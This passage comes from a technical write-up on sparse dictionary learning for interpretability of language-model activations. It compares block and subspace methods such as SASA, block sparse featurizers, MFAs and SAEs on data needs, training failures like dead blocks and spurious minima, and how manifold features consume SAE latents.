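activations, where $L$ is the dimension of the activations, $t$ is the feature's length and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. This grows only with the square of $d$.

For small features, the formulas imply that subspaces need more data than lines, but only because the second formula is extremely loose. Covering a circle to within 5% takes 32 lines, for which the first formula gives about 200 activations, while the second gives 2.5 million for the plane. The theorem assumes a single feature without noise, and in that case two activations in different directions determine the plane exactly. In general, $d$ random activations are enough to determine a $d$-dimensional subspace. So subspaces need less data in this idealised setting,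 and their advantage is larger than the theorem shows. We don't know how much of that advantage remains when other features are active.

SASA and the SAEs in the main GPT-2 comparison all trained on the same 300 million tokens, so the experiments don't show whether SASA learns from less data. Training each on increasing amounts of text would show this.

### What goes wrong in training?

The most common problem is dead blocks. If the ranking never selects a block, it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and can't improve. Both groups add an auxiliary loss that trains unselected units to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed. Fel and colleagues use the next $k$ blocks in the ranking for this. A block that is always near the bottom of the ranking would still get no gradient, so initialization matters. For the vanilla BSF, they initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder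 and scale it so that the block norms are about the right size. They say this removes most dead blocks without an auxiliary loss.

Dalili and Mahdavi's auxiliary loss applies to dead coordinates, which are those inactive for 100 training steps (about 410,000 tokens) on GPT-2 or 1,000 steps on Mistral. It uses the dead coordinates with the largest values, up to 384 on GPT-2 and 256 on Mistral. These coordinates are selected individually, so the loss may train only some of a block's directions.

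A second problem is scale drift, in which a block rises in the ranking just by enlarging its code and shrinking its directions. SASA and the vanilla BSF limit the directions' lengths, but this doesn't completely protect the ranking, because a block's directions can be nearly parallel. If two unit directions are 10 degrees apart, the code $(5.7, -5.7)$ has a norm of 8.1 but contributes a vector of length 1. The Grassmannian BSF avoids this by keeping the directions perpendicular. Fel and colleagues found that the directions drift too slowly to need correcting at every training step.

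The Group Lasso BSF does not fix the number of active blocks, and adjusting the penalty's strength alone controlled that number poorly. Fel and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only when the number exceeds a target. The penalty's shrinkage still leaves most dimensions of large blocks nearly unused.

The main difficulty with MFAs is placing the initial centroids. Shafran and colleagues place them by running K-means on 4 million activations, about 125 per region in their largest models. In one comparison, training took about 28,000 steps after K-means and 39,000 from random centroids. Starting from randomly chosen activations took 26,000 steps and avoids clustering, which would help with very large datasets, but the final fit was worse than with K-means.

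The designs also use one block size for every feature, and the best size depends on the task. With 12,288 directions and 30 active numbers, Dalili and Mahdavi compared 15 active two-dimensional blocks with five active six-dimensional ones. The smaller blocks had lower first-letter absorption, at 7.7% against 14.9%, but higher concept-family absorption, at 19.3% against 7.9%. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing block sizes, which could solve this, but they couldn't get features to settle in blocks of the right size.

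### Spurious minima

Training can also settle on a suboptimal solution. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse this for SAEs and related models in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an approximate loss that is accurate when features are so sparse that two are rarely active at once. For a fixed pattern of which features activate which latents, this loss is convex in the encoder when the decoder is held fixed, and vice versa. Within one such pattern, training can reach a point where changing the encoder or decoder alone doesn't lower the loss, even though a different pattern would give a lower one.

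Their example has two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and two latents. The first latent is active for both features and reconstructs each as $(0.5, 0.5)$. The second latent is dead. The gradient is zero and the total squared error is 1, but giving each feature its own latent would reduce the error to 0.

The theory assumes that each feature is a nonnegative multiple of one direction, so it doesn't directly cover blocks. Part of the argument still applies to SASA and the vanilla BSF, because their selection step either keeps a number unchanged or sets it to zero. With the selected blocks fixed, their reconstruction error is still convex in the encoder and the decoder separately. This part doesn't apply to the Group Lasso BSF, which shrinks its codes, or to the Grassmannian BSF, which can't change its encoder and decoder separately.

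The same problem can occur with blocks, for example when the data contain two circles in perpendicular planes, one present at a time, and the dictionary has two two-dimensional blocks. If one block is active for both circles and reproduces one axis of each plane, while the other block is dead, half the variance is missing. The gradient is again zero, because no other plane would let the first block do better on its own. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw something similar in practice, where single blocks held several unrelated line segments.

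Widening the dictionary enough to remove these minima is impractical. Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that dictionary learning with an L1 penalty has a convex reformulation if there are at least $n(n+1)/2$ latents for $n$ data points, which would be about $4.5 \times 10^{16}$ latents for 300 million activations. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which ties some learned features to directions the researcher already knows. Guided Group Featurizers use labels, and found one good block for every feature on the synthetic benchmark. Both methods rely on outside knowledge, so neither helps much with features that nobody has thought of.

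### Can manifolds use up an SAE's latents?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath model SAE training as the division of a limited number of latents among features. In a simple version, the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving it $n_i$ latents leaves a squared error proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. With $N$ latents in total, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i i^{-(1+\alpha)}\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

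At the minimum, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that get at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the latents however wide the SAE is, and the number of features learned grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

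The value of $\beta$ depends on the manifold. When one latent is active at a time, doubling the number of latents on a circle divides the squared error by four, so $\beta = 2$. For a feature that fills a sphere in six dimensions, $\beta$ is only 0.4. If $\alpha = 1$, the tenth feature is 100 times rarer than the first. Circles would then do little harm, but with six-dimensional features, an SAE with ten times as many latents would learn only about five times as many features. If frequency were instead inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words, $\alpha$ would be near zero and neither kind of manifold would cause the problem.

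Real SAEs can also use several latents for one feature, and then the error need not follow a power law. For example, the TopK SAE in Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic test kept features compact when its budget was large enough, so extra latents would have had little left to reconstruct.

The evidence from language models doesn't settle which case is typical. The 77 latents that respond to month names in a published Mistral SAE are about 0.1% of its dictionary, but there may be many other manifolds. He and colleagues found that, on attention outputs, SAEs with 65,000 latents recovered Qwen3's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. They suggest that the wider SAEs split and absorb more features, though they didn't test this. A better test would be to train SAEs of several widths on the same layer and count the latents for one known manifold. If their share of the dictionary stayed constant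 as width increased, the SAEs would be in the harmful regime.
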